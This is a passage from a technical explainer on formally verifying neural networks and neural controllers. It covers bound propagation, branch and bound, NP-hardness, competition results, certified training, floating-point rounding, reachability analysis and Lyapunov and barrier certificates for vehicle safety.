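and the claim that $y\le 1.5$ for every $x$ between −1 and 1. The claim is true, because $y$ is the absolute value of $x$ and never exceeds 1. A verifier doesn't recognise the absolute value, so it has to work from the weights.

The cheapest method is interval arithmetic, which carries a lower and an upper limit through the network layer by layer. If the inputs to a layer lie between $l$ and $u$, its sums lie between

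$$W^+l+W^-u+b \quad\text{and}\quad W^+u+W^-l+b,$$

where $W^+$ keeps only the positive weights and $W^-$ only the negative ones. In the example both sums lie between −1 and 1, so each neuron outputs between 0 and 1, and the total lies between 0 and 2. Since 2 is more than 1.5, the method can't decide. The limit is too high because interval arithmetic treats the two neurons as independent. For both to output 1, $x$ would have to be 1 and −1 at once.

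Linear bounds avoid this by keeping each limit as a formula in $x$. If a neuron's sum $z$ ranges from $l<0$ to $u>0$, the neuron is unstable, and

$$\lambda z\ \le\ \text{ReLU}(z)\ \le\ \frac{u\,(z-l)}{u-l}\qquad\text{for any }\lambda\text{ from 0 to 1}.$$

With $l=-1$ and $u=1$, the upper limits are $(x+1)/2$ for one neuron and $(1-x)/2$ for the other. Adding them cancels $x$ and leaves $y\le 1$, which proves the claim.

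The slope $\lambda$ of the lower limit can be chosen freely, and the choice affects how tight the resulting limit on $y$ is. In the example, $y\ge(\lambda_1-\lambda_2)x$, so equal slopes give the exact lower limit of 0, while slopes of 1 and 0 give only −1. The verifier α,β-CROWN, which won the field's main competition every year from 2021 to 2026, tunes these slopes by gradient ascent.

Splitting the input range also works. For $x$ between 0 and 1, one neuron is always on and the other always off, so $y=x$ and even interval arithmetic gives a limit of 1. In the other half of the range, the on and off neurons are swapped and the limit is again 1.

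Linear bounds are often too loose to prove a property without splitting the problem into cases. For example, the larger of two numbers $a$ and $b$ is $b+\text{ReLU}(a-b)$. If both lie between 0 and 1, the maximum output is 1, but interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 2 and linear bounds give 1.5. Proving that the output stays below 1.2 therefore requires considering separately the cases where the neuron is on and off. The output is $a$ when the neuron is on and $b$ when it is off, so it never exceeds 1.

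In *branch and bound*, the verifier computes linear bounds for the whole region. If they don't settle the claim, it splits the region on an input or an unstable neuron and tries each part again. With $k$ unstable neurons, there can be up to $2^k$ cases, or about a billion for 30 neurons. Usually the bounds settle many branches early, because fixing one neuron narrows the ranges of others. α,β-CROWN also computes the bounds for thousands of branches at once on a graphics processor (GPU).

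### Worst-case hardness

Deciding whether a ReLU network has an input that violates a given condition is NP-complete. For a fixed pattern of active and inactive neurons, the network is linear, so linear programming can quickly check whether any input produces that pattern and violates the condition. But no known algorithm solves the whole problem quickly for every network. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, credit the NP-completeness proof to the 2017 paper on the Reluplex verifier.

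The proof translates a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. The puzzle has $v$ true-or-false variables and $c$ clauses such as "$a$ or $b$ or not $d$", and asks whether some assignment makes every clause true. A network can represent each variable as an input between 0 and 1. The neuron

$$\text{ReLU}(d-a-b)$$

outputs 1 if the clause above is false and 0 if it is true, so adding up one such neuron per clause counts the false clauses. Inputs between 0 and 1 could cheat, so the network also computes $\text{ReLU}(x)-\text{ReLU}(2x-1)$ for each variable, which is zero only at 0 and 1. The query claims that the two totals are never both zero. Any counterexample solves the puzzle, so a fast verifier for all networks would also be a fast solver for 3-SAT.

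This hardness result means that no verifier can be fast on every network unless 3-SAT can be solved quickly. It implies little about a particular trained network over a particular region, where most neurons may be stable. The translation also needs a separate input for each variable. With one hidden layer and a fixed number of inputs, the number of on-off patterns to check grows much more slowly than $2^m$ as the number of neurons $m$ rises.

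Networks built from logic problems can be easy for some tools to verify. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report on a benchmark of 100 such networks with up to 100 variables. Each network has one hidden layer of $c+2v$ neurons, where $c$ is the number of clauses in the problem and $v$ the number of variables. Three of the seven tools decided every case correctly, while PyRAT decided 59.

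### From Reluplex to two minutes

In 2017, Katz, Barrett and colleagues used Reluplex to prove properties of the 45 public ACAS Xu networks, each with about 13,000 parameters. One property requires that a network never return "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is directly ahead and approaching, within stated ranges of distance and speed.

Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints. It temporarily lets a neuron's output violate its ReLU constraint and corrects these violations one at a time. It splits a neuron into on and off cases only when repeated corrections fail, which avoids many splits.

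The standard test set checks four properties on all 45 networks and six more on one network each, for 186 queries in total. Kaulen and colleagues note that the original run times ranged from seconds to days, and that some queries never finished. Their 2025 competition allowed 116 seconds per query. Three tools decided all 186, proving the property in 139 and finding a counterexample in 47. One of them, nnenum, ran without a GPU, so faster GPUs cannot explain the whole improvement.

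A quarter of the properties were therefore false for the network in question. Testing could have found some of these faults but could not have produced the 139 proofs. Each proof covers only its own property. A network that never returns "clear of conflict" in a head-on encounter, for example, may still advise turning the wrong way.

### The verification competitions

Research groups have compared their verifiers at VNN-COMP every year since 2020. An instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit. The organisers run all tools on cloud machines of equal cost and allow up to six hours in total per benchmark. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, a timeout earns none and a wrong answer loses 150. The best tool on each benchmark gets 100, and the others get scores in proportion to their points.

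In 2025, the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) had 16 benchmarks in its regular track, each chosen by at least half the teams, and nine more in an extended track. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of July 2026, when the regular track had grown to 24 benchmarks and 13 tools took part.

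| Tool | Regular track 2025 (maximum 1,600) | Regular track 2026 (maximum 2,400) |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,566.9 | 2,344.0 |
| Vibecheck | did not enter | 2,278.6 |
| PyRAT | 1,228.4 | 1,813.6 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,430.2 | 1,725.5 |
| NNV | 796.4 | 1,149.5 |
| CORA | 987.2 | 1,055.5 |
| nnenum | 740.3 | 489.3 |
| SobolBox | 593.3 | 450.8 |

In 2026 α,β-CROWN decided 3,164 of the 3,373 regular-track instances, or 94%. Many of the instances were easy. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal tool that tries an attack and then computes linear bounds without splitting, decided 46%. Vibecheck came second. Its developers had Claude Code, an AI coding tool, write it over two months, and the organisers classed none of its regular-track answers as incorrect.

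The 2025 results show how weakly difficulty depends on the number of parameters.

| Benchmark (2025) | Parameters | Inputs | Share decided by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 100% |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 100% |
| Image generator with distance estimator | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 100% |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 62.5% |
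| Fully connected image classifiers | 575,000 to 1.1 million | 784 or 3,072 | 85.0% |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 64.5% |
| TinyImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 87.5% |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | about 150,000 | 100% |

VGG16 has about 2,000 times as many parameters as the vision transformers, yet α,β-CROWN decided all its instances. It also decided every instance for the networks with five inputs or fewer, some of which have tens of millions of parameters. This is encouraging for controllers that take only a few measured quantities as input.

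The shares depend heavily on how the proposers chose the instances. VGG16 had only 18, some of which changed a single pixel. For the transformers and the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet classifiers, the proposers removed the instances that a simple method could already prove, so a share of 64.5% on the rest doesn't mean that a third of all images can't be verified. Results from different years are not directly comparable either. α,β-CROWN's share on CIFAR-100 rose to 80.0% in 2026, but the number of counterexamples also changed, which suggests that the organisers drew different instances.

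The way a network is written can make it harder to verify even if its function stays the same. Suppose a neuron is always on, so that it simply passes on its sum $z$. An engineer could replace it with

$$t+\text{ReLU}(z-t)-\text{ReLU}(t-z),$$

which always equals $z$. If $t$ lies inside the range of $z$, both new neurons are unstable. The ReluSplitter benchmark systematically destabilises stable neurons in older test networks, including those for ACAS Xu. In 2025 α,β-CROWN decided 77.7% of its instances. nnenum, which had decided every ordinary ACAS Xu query, managed 10.9%.

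### Wrong proofs

Some verifiers return wrong answers. A counterexample is easy to check by running the network, but a claimed proof can't be checked this way. One 2025 benchmark therefore used 50 false properties, with counterexamples hidden where ordinary attacks rarely find them. NeuralSAT reported that it had proved 12 of the properties, and CORA reported 18. Only α,β-CROWN found all 50 counterexamples, though its team had proposed the benchmark.

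The main scoring gave points for these false proofs. The organisers also counted the results with a rounding tolerance of one millionth when checking whether a counterexample broke the property. Under this second rule, incorrect answers rose from 5 to 17 for NeuralSAT and from 2 to 20 for CORA. These increases match the 12 and 18 false proofs.

The CIFAR-100 results had a similar problem. NNV claimed 190 proofs on 200 instances and came first under the main rule. But α,β-CROWN had found counterexamples for 29 of the 200, so at least 19 of NNV's proofs were wrong, and exactly 19 counted as incorrect under the second rule. NNV's developers say that for larger networks they use a statistical method that gives only probabilistic guarantees, which may explain the errors.

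An engineer who relies on a proof therefore also relies on the verifier. Running several independent tools helps, as these cases show, but it is better for the verifier to output its proof in small steps that a much simpler program can check. Kaulen and colleagues name this as a long-term goal for the competition.

### Using several processors

Computing linear bounds requires storing the network's weights and the bounds' coefficients, which standard tools keep on a single GPU. Vorobyov and Ilyushin split the work across two GPUs, using techniques developed for training large models.

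In tensor parallelism, each GPU handles half of every weight matrix and half of the coefficients. On a network with 262,144 neurons in one hidden layer, this cut peak memory from 26.8 to 13.5 GB per GPU. For deeper networks, the method uses interval arithmetic on some layers because the GPUs would otherwise have to exchange intermediate bounds constantly. The resulting bounds are still sound, but looser. In tests, they matched the single-GPU bounds almost exactly for two-layer networks, but differed by 2.5 to 6 for four-layer networks and by almost 800 for a six-layer network, where they are unlikely to prove anything.

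Fully sharded data parallelism splits only the stored weights across GPUs and reassembles each layer's matrix just before use. This leaves the bounds bit-for-bit unchanged. Peak memory falls by only 34–39% on wide networks, because every GPU still holds all the coefficients. Vorobyov and Ilyushin used this method to complete a proof for one of the CIFAR-100 classifiers.

Both methods let larger networks fit into memory, but neither reduces the number of cases that branch and bound may have to examine. Once splitting starts, the tuned slopes for individual neurons use more memory than the weights, so sharing out the weights helps less on the hardest queries.

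### Training for easier proofs

Engineers can also make proofs easier during training. In 2018 Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues added a penalty for unstable neurons to the training loss:

$$-\tanh(1+l\,u),$$

summed over all neurons, where $l$ and $u$ are the limits on a neuron's sum. The product $l\,u$ is positive if the neuron is stable and negative if it is unstable. The hand-built neuron for the following gap is always off at the benchmark's starting states, so its penalty there is about −1. For gaps between 40 and 60 it is unstable, and its penalty is about +1. In their image experiments, removing small weights made some intractable queries tractable, and the stability penalty then sped up verification by a further factor of 4 to 13.

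*Certified training* includes the bounds in the loss. In 2018 Gowal and colleagues showed that interval arithmetic works well for this. For each training image, they compute a lower bound on the score of the correct class and upper bounds on the scores of the others under the allowed perturbations, and minimise the loss on those bounds. This training favours weights that give tight interval bounds, but it also discourages useful functions whose bounds are loose, such as the absolute-value network, which would be penalised for an output of 2 that it never produces.

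Newer methods reduce this side effect. MTL-IBP, which De Palma and colleagues published in 2024, minimises a weighted mix of the loss under attack and the loss from interval bounds. A lower weight on the interval loss lets the network fit the data more closely but loosens its bounds, so a complete verifier has to finish the proof. Ladner and colleagues report results for six image classifiers trained with this method. For each network, α,β-CROWN had up to 1,000 seconds on each of 10,000 test images.

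| Images and largest change per pixel | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard width | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard width | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard width | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
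| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

Certification greatly reduces accuracy at the larger perturbation. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks that Raghunathan and colleagues tested at 8/255 had an ordinary accuracy of 84–87% without extra data, compared with about 57% for the certified networks. The comparison is rough because the architectures differ, but a gap of almost 30 points is still large enough to matter. A camera-based system certified at this level would misclassify over 40% of undisturbed images.

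Part of the wide network's apparent disadvantage comes from the verifier's time limit. At 2/255, it has better ordinary accuracy than the narrower network, but its certified accuracy is almost 6 points lower and it has over twice as many undecided images. If all the undecided images were robust, the wide network would reach 74.6% and the narrower one 72.6%. The results therefore show which network is easier to verify, but not which is more robust. The 2,994 timeouts for the six networks took about 35 days of machine time, at 1,000 seconds each.

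None of this shows that a small controller would lose as much. The ACAS Xu networks were not trained for verification, yet current tools prove or disprove their standard properties within two minutes.

### Why looser bounds can train better networks

Training with interval bounds often gives higher certified accuracy than training with tighter linear bounds. This is surprising because tighter bounds penalize the network less for outputs it never produces. In 2022 Jovanović and colleagues traced the effect to how the loss behaves as the weights change.

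With linear bounds, a small change in the weights can make the loss jump. A common rule sets the slope $\lambda$ of the lower limit to 1 if $u$ is larger than $|l|$, and to 0 otherwise. If such a change moves a neuron's range from $[-1, 1.01]$ to $[-1, 0.99]$, the slope drops from 1 to 0 and the lower limit at $z=-1$ jumps from −1 to 0. Gradient descent works poorly with such jumps because it relies on small steps having small effects. Interval limits, by contrast, change continuously. Jovanović and colleagues also found that the loss from tighter bounds can depend on the weights in a more complicated way, which makes it harder to minimise.

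In 2024 Balauca and colleagues smoothed out the jumps by averaging the loss over small random changes to the weights. Training with tighter bounds could then produce better networks than training with interval bounds. The paradox therefore seems to be an optimisation problem that better methods can reduce, so engineers may not have to choose between tight bounds and good training.

### Limits of convex relaxations

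Replacing a ReLU with linear limits is a convex relaxation, which means replacing its bent graph with a larger region without dents that is easier to compute with. In 2019 Salman and colleagues tested how much such bounds could improve while the verifier still relaxed each neuron separately. They used 22 years of processor time to compute the best possible bounds of this kind for a range of image classifiers. These were only slightly better than bounds that are quicker to compute, and a large gap remained between the robustness they could prove and the robustness measured by attacking the networks.

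For some functions, no ReLU network gives exact bounds on every input range when each neuron is relaxed separately. Baader and colleagues proved in 2024 that this is true even of the larger of two inputs. For example, when both inputs lie between 0 and 1, the network $b+\text{ReLU}(a-b)$ gets an upper bound of 1.5 instead of 1. More neurons or a different layout might reduce the error, but can't remove it for every input range. This matters in practice because controllers routinely pick the highest score.

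By contrast, Baader, Mirman and Vechev had already proved in 2020 that for any continuous function on a bounded region, there is a ReLU network that approximates it as closely as desired and has nearly exact interval bounds. The two results are compatible because nearly exact bounds are a weaker requirement than exact ones. But the network in the proof may need an enormous number of neurons, and the theorem doesn't show that gradient descent would find it.

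These theorems limit only verifiers that never split the problem into cases. A single split makes the bounds exact for the function that returns the larger of two inputs. The accuracy lost in certified training therefore comes from training with bounds that are quick to compute, not from any proven limit on what networks can represent. Engineers use these bounds because running a complete verifier at every training step would take far too long.

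### Proofs about real numbers and programs that round

Most verifiers treat a network as a function of real numbers, but a computer stores numbers with limited precision, usually 32 bits, and rounds after every operation. The order of additions can therefore change the result. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds back to 100,000,000, so subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0. If the program subtracts before adding the 1, it gets 1.

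*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with SoftSign, an activation function that computes $x/(1+|x|)$. With real numbers, a larger input never gives a smaller output. In 32-bit arithmetic, an input of 15 gives 0.9375, but an input of about 15.000003 gives 0.93749994. A proof for real numbers that the function never decreases therefore does not hold for the program.

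An error of that size is harmless by itself, but errors accumulate in a large network. They also vary with the hardware and the order of operations. Manino and colleagues cite work showing that these discrepancies can invalidate many of network verifiers' proofs. An attacker who knows how a system rounds could search for such cases. The verifier may also round in its own calculations. PyRAT's developers state that their tool accounts for this rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor.

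In 2025, the competition's organisers found counterexamples that, because of rounding, broke a property on one machine but not on another, so they had to change their rules. The 2026 rules specify the software version used for checking. A counterexample whose output breaks the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001 still earns full points but no longer counts as evidence against another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues concede that borderline cases still depend on numerical details.

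Verifying the program itself would avoid the mismatch. Manino and colleagues tested eight general-purpose software verifiers, which reason about C code and its exact arithmetic, on 912 small programs with known correct answers. The programs ranged from single activation functions to complete networks with up to 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools gave the correct answer for 11% of the programs, a wrong one for 3%, and no verdict on the rest, so about one verdict in five was wrong. The tools could not reliably check more than one layer at a time. Supplying the code of mathematical functions such as tanh, which the tools otherwise have to make assumptions about, did not visibly improve the results.

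Several tools did much better after an earlier version of this benchmark appeared, but for now an engineer can prove properties of either a large idealised network or a tiny piece of real code. An engineer can connect the two by leaving a margin. If an analysis shows that rounding can change an output by at most 0.001, a real-number proof that $y\le1.499$ also establishes $y\le1.5$ for the program. The margin makes the property slightly harder to prove, and the rounding analysis has to cover the exact code and hardware that the vehicle will use.

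## Proving that the controlled vehicle stays safe over time

A correct proof about a network's output does not show that the vehicle will stay safe, because it leaves out the physics of how the vehicle moves. Suppose a verifier has proved that a cruise controller's network commands full braking whenever the gap is within 8 metres of the required minimum. At 30 m/s, that minimum is 10 + 1.4 × 30 = 52 metres. If the gap is 60 metres and the car in front is travelling at only 10 m/s, the network brakes as proved. But even if the vehicle immediately slows at 5 m/s², the gap falls below the minimum after about 0.7 seconds.

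A proof that the vehicle stays safe has to cover many steps of the closed loop. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) compares the main approaches. Sampling simulates many runs and can find failures, but gives no guarantee about runs it did not simulate. Reachability analysis encloses every state the closed loop can enter. Certificate methods look for a function of the state whose values rule out unsafe behaviour.

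### One step of a reachability proof

The *reachable set* consists of all states that the closed loop can enter from a given set of starting states. The cruise benchmark has six state variables: the position, speed and acceleration of each car. Sasaki and colleagues give the equation for each car's acceleration $a$ as

$$\dot a = -2a + 2a_c - 0.0001\,v^2,$$

where $a_c$ is the commanded acceleration and $v$ the speed. The car therefore takes a second or so to reach the commanded acceleration.

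The analysis first computes the ranges of the network's inputs from the ranges of the starting states. The set speed is 30 and the time gap is 1.4. The car's own speed lies between 30 and 30.2, the distance between 79 and 100, and the relative speed between 1.8 and 2.2. A network verifier then bounds the output command over these input ranges. Suppose the bounds are −1 and 1.

The tool then computes how the plant evolves over the 0.1 seconds until the next command. The car's acceleration ends between −0.19 and 0.17 and its speed between 29.99 and 30.21. The car has moved forward by about 3.0 and the lead car by about 3.2, so the gap is between 79.2 and 100.2. The largest gap the rule can require is 10 + 1.4 × 30.21 = 52.3, so the rule holds. The tool must also bound the states between commands, because the rule applies at every moment. It then starts the next step from the new ranges, and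 runs 50 steps in all to cover five seconds.

### How enclosures grow

Separate ranges for each variable do not capture how the variables depend on each other. The box above includes a car at the highest speed receiving the strongest acceleration, even if the network always brakes the faster cars.

This error can ruin a proof within a few steps. For example, if the plant is $x_{t+1}=x_t+u_t$ with $u_t=-0.5x_t$, and $x$ starts between −1 and 1, each step halves $x$. But if the analysis treats the ranges of $x$ and $u$ as independent, $x$ lies between −1 and 1 and $u$ between −0.5 and 0.5, so their sum can lie anywhere between −1.5 and 1.5. The enclosure grows by half at every step, and after 50 steps it is about 640 million times as wide as the starting set.

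Better tools keep track of how the command depends on the state. CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach describe the plant's states with Taylor models, which are polynomials in the starting state plus an interval that bounds the remaining error. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, which also describe a set through shared variables. For the linear controller above, either method would find that the deviation halves.

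A real network is nonlinear, so some error remains, and it grows with the size of the set. Suppose the closed loop halves the radius $r$ of a set at each step while the approximation adds $r^2$. A set of radius 0.4 then shrinks to 0.36 and keeps shrinking. One of radius 0.6 grows to 0.66, then 0.77, and soon becomes too large to be useful. If the larger set is split into two of radius 0.3, both shrink.

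The number of pieces the starting set must be divided into multiplies with every uncertain variable, as does the number of bins used to measure data coverage. For a quadrotor benchmark with six uncertain starting values, CROWN-Reach divided the starting set into 1,024 pieces and took 58 minutes. CORA proved the same property in 33 seconds, so a better description of the sets can save far more time than extra processors. JuliaReach could prove it only for starting ranges a hundredth as wide, which took 10 seconds. Covering the original set would require $10^{12}$ boxes of that size, and checking them all would take about 300,000 years on the same machine.

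Akinwande and colleagues also work backwards from the unsafe states. If no starting state can lead into the unsafe set, the system is safe. To prove this, the tool must overestimate the set of states that could lead there. To prove that a vehicle reaches its goal, it must instead underestimate the set of states that are certain to get there. Working backwards through a network is harder than working forwards, because many inputs can produce the same output. They combine the two directions to reduce computation, but say that highly precise methods still scale poorly.

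### The ARCH competition

In the 2026 competition that Sasaki and colleagues report, four tools attempted 12 benchmarks on the same server. The table gives results for 11 of the benchmarks, with a separate row for each controller when a benchmark has two. It includes times only for the tools that reached the stated result.

| Benchmark | State variables | Result | Run time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | all four tools proved it | 0.1–3.2 s |
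| Single pendulum | 2 | three tools proved it | 0.6–4.1 s |
| Cart with a rotating weight (ReLU controller) | 4 | three tools proved it | 2.9–66 s |
| Unicycle | 4 | three tools proved it | 7–11 s |
| Attitude control | 6 | three tools proved it | 3.2–7.2 s |
| Robot navigation, standard controller | 4 | two tools proved it | 135–412 s |
| Robot navigation, robust controller | 4 | all four tools proved it | 2.3–33 s |
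| Double pendulum, "less robust" controller | 4 | two tools proved it | 67–825 s |
| Double pendulum, "more robust" controller | 4 | three tools found a violation | 0.4–5.6 s |
| Aeroplane | 12 | three tools found a violation | 1.9–6.8 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | two tools proved it | 33–3,466 s |
| Cart-pole | 4 | one tool proved it for a smaller starting set | 227 s |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | no tool decided it | – |

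The networks are small, with at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers each, although verifiers can handle much larger networks in isolation. The number of state variables is a poor guide to difficulty. Three tools refuted the aeroplane property within seconds despite its 12 variables, because one run that violates a property is enough to refute it. The two double pendulum controllers face different requirements, so the failure of the "more robust" one does not show that robustness made it less safe.

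Both unsolved benchmarks have only four state variables. The cart-pole controller issues a command every 0.02 seconds, so ten seconds of balancing takes 500 steps. CORA's proof shrinks each starting range to 40% of its original width, which leaves 2.6% of the original volume. In the docking benchmark, the permitted speed depends on the distance to the other spacecraft. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to this nonlinear rule. But CORA's enclosures also grew extremely large over time while its simulated runs stayed stable, so accumulated error is probably part of the cause.

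The previous year's competition used the same benchmarks and hardware. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) lists five tools, one of which, NNV, did not return in 2026. The other four reached essentially the same verdicts in both years, and the two hardest benchmarks remained unsolved. JuliaReach became much faster on some problems, cutting its time on the double pendulum from 40 minutes to 14, but slowed from 5.2 seconds to 7.6 on the robust navigation controller.

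Tools can reach different results on the same benchmark because they model the control loop differently. The pendulum benchmark specifies that the network updates its command every 0.05 seconds, but the tool immrax models continuous updates. Under continuous control the pendulum reaches its safe range too late, so immrax reports a violation where the other three tools report a proof. For attitude control, immrax's results table lists a violation, but the accompanying text reports a proof.

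The navigation benchmark gives the clearest evidence that the training method affects how hard a closed-loop proof is. Both controllers have two layers of 64 neurons, but the standard one learned from individual states and the robust one from whole sets of states. CORA needed 412 seconds and repeated splitting to verify the standard controller, but only 2.3 seconds to verify the robust one. CROWN-Reach used 640 pieces for the standard controller and 25 for the robust one. These figures measure only ease of proof, so they don't show whether the robust controller drives the robot less efficiently.

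### What the VerticalCAS results mean

In the twelfth benchmark, VerticalCAS, an aircraft starts 129 to 133 ft above another and is descending towards it. They will lose horizontal separation in 25 seconds. The rule requires more than 100 ft of vertical separation at each of the next ten seconds, whichever acceleration the pilot chooses among those the advisory allows. The tools checked four descent rates and up to two simplified pilots: one who always picks the middle acceleration, and one who always picks the acceleration that brings the two aircraft closer together.

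| Starting descent rate | Middle acceleration | Worst acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 19.5 ft/s | proved | proved |
| 22.5 ft/s | proved | violated |
| 25.5 ft/s | violated | violated |
| 28.5 ft/s | violated | violated |

Every answer took less than 0.4 seconds. We can infer little about the networks from the violations at the two fastest descent rates, because no advisory could have prevented them. The strongest upward acceleration the benchmark allows is 10.7 ft/s². Even with this acceleration, an aircraft descending at 28.5 ft/s has at most 133 − 57 + 21.5 = 97.5 ft of separation after two seconds. At 25.5 ft/s, an aircraft that starts 129 ft above the other has 99.5 ft. A violation is also not a near collision, since the aircraft are still many seconds apart horizontally when it occurs.

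The proofs also cover fewer behaviours than the rule allows. A pilot who chooses among three accelerations at each of ten steps can produce up to 59,049 sequences, and the two simplified pilots cover only two of them. Always moving closer is not necessarily the worst choice over the whole encounter, because a milder response early might lead the network to issue weaker advice later.

### Lyapunov functions and barrier certificates

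The cruise-control proof covers five seconds. It would extend to unlimited time if every state reachable after five seconds lay inside the starting set, but by then the lead car has slowed from 32 to about 23, which is outside that set. A certificate can guarantee safety without a time limit.

A *Lyapunov function* $V$ gives every state a number that falls as the system approaches its target, much as a ball loses height when it rolls into a bowl. If $g(x)$ is the state one step after $x$ and $x^*$ is the target, the conditions are

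$$V(x^*)=0,\qquad V(x)>0\ \text{ and }\ V(g(x))<V(x)\quad\text{for } x\neq x^*.$$

Engineers usually check these conditions inside a box. A run could leave the box even while $V$ falls, so the certified region is only a set of the form $V(x)\le c$ that lies entirely inside the box. A run that starts in this set can't leave it, because leaving would require $V$ to rise.

A *barrier certificate* proves only that the system stays out of trouble, not that it reaches a target. It is a function $B$ that is at most zero at every starting state and positive at every unsafe state. In addition, $B(g(x))\le 0$ must hold whenever $B(x)\le 0$. A run that starts at or below zero therefore never becomes unsafe. (Engineers also use barrier functions to filter commands during operation.)

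The gap rule cannot serve as its own barrier, as the car closing at 20 m/s showed. The certificate also has to include the closing speed $w$. Under full braking at 5 m/s², the required gap shrinks by 1.4 × 5 = 7 metres every second, so the margin falls only while $w$ is above 7. If the lead car holds its speed, a suitable barrier for a gap $D$ is

$$B = 10 + 1.4v + \frac{\max(0,\,w-7)^2}{10} - D.$$

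At 30 m/s with a closing speed of 20 m/s, this requires a gap of 68.9 metres instead of 52. To complete the proof, an engineer would have to show that the network brakes hard enough to keep $B$ from rising above zero.

For complicated plants, engineers may not know a formula for $V$ or $B$, so they train a second network to represent it. They can build some of the required conditions into the network's structure. For example, for any network $\varphi$ and any $c>0$, the function $V(x)=|\varphi(x)-\varphi(x^*)|+c\,\|x-x^*\|$ is zero at the target $x^*$ and positive everywhere else, so training only has to make $V$ fall along every run.

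In counterexample-guided training, the program adjusts the controller and certificate on a sample of states, searches for states that violate a certificate condition, adds them to the sample, and trains again. When the search finds no more, a sound verifier checks the whole region. Ya-Chien Chang and colleagues used such a loop in 2019 to train controllers together with Lyapunov functions. Sometimes a counterexample shows that the claimed region is too large. Suppose the plant is $x_{t+1}=1.1x_t+u_t$, with the command $u_t$ limited to between −1 and 1. From $x=11$, the strongest correction gives 12.1 − 1 = 11.1, so no controller can reduce the deviation, however it is trained.

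Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, show how to run the final check with the verifier that won the neural network verification competitions. They combine the plant, controller and certificate into one function that computes $V(g(x))-V(x)$, and the verifier applies branch and bound to it over a box of states.

Splitting alone may never finish near the target. With $V(x)=|x|$ and a closed loop that halves $x$, interval arithmetic over the range from $a$ to $b$ bounds the change in $V$ by $0.5b-a$. This is negative only if $b$ is less than $2a$, which is impossible for a range that starts at zero. Li and colleagues therefore allow a small tolerance. On its own, a tolerance of one millionth would let $V$ keep rising slowly forever. Their example code also requires $V$ to fall by a tenth at each step, apart from the tolerance, so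 $V$ eventually settles at or below $10^{-5}$. This guarantees that the system gets very close to the target.

Requiring a faster fall reduces the region that an engineer can certify. In the plant with limited commands, take $V(x)=|x|$ and require $V$ to fall by a fraction $\kappa$ at each step. At a large deviation, the best possible next state is $1.1x-1$, so the requirement can hold only up to

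$$|x|\le\frac{1}{0.1+\kappa}.$$

The certified region extends almost to 10 with no minimum rate, to 5 with a required fall of 10% per step, and to 2 with a required fall of 40%. The actuator's limited strength causes this trade-off between the size of the region and the guaranteed rate, so it holds for any network and any hand-written control law.

The method also limits the certified region. In 2024, Lujie Yang and colleagues certified controllers for systems that included a pendulum and a planar quadrotor with six state variables. They required $V$ to fall only inside the region they meant to certify, rather than throughout a box. This removed an unnecessary restriction on the networks, and the certified regions were larger than in earlier work.

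### Proofs that cover unlimited time and implementation error

Most closed-loop proofs assume that the vehicle carries out the network's calculation exactly. *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels* (Teuber, Lohar and Beckert, 2025) allows for errors in sensing, computation and actuation, and its guarantee has no time limit.

They start from a *control envelope*, which is a rule that lists the safe commands in each state. Somebody must first prove, in a logic for physical systems, that the vehicle stays safe for ever if every command obeys the envelope. The proof rests on an invariant, a condition that is true at the start and that every permitted step preserves. The remaining task is to show that the network always obeys the envelope. For errors in the command, this becomes

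$$\text{if } x \text{ satisfies the invariant and } |\varepsilon|\le\delta,\ \text{then } f_\theta(x)+\varepsilon \text{ is a safe command in } x.$$

An ordinary network verifier can check this, since it concerns a single evaluation of the network. A property of the network is enough here because the earlier proof already covers the plant.

Some envelopes are safe only if the vehicle carries out each command exactly. Teuber and colleagues describe a robot at distance $p$ from a wall that chooses a speed $v$ towards it every $T$ seconds. The rule $Tv\le p$ prevents a collision if the robot moves at exactly the chosen speed. But if the robot can't reverse and is already touching the wall, its only safe speed is zero, and any error towards the wall causes a collision. Braking earlier doesn't help, because small errors can still push the robot forward at every step. If the robot can reverse,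 it can allow for an error of up to $\delta$ by choosing $v$ so that $T(v+\delta)\le p$.

A published envelope for cruise control had the same weakness, because it relied on the car braking at exactly its maximum rate. Teuber and colleagues revised it and proved the new version safe. Such a revision reduces performance somewhat. If a car might brake at 4 m/s² when its controller commands 5, it needs 50 metres instead of 40 to eliminate a closing speed of 20 m/s, so the controller has to brake earlier or follow at a greater distance.

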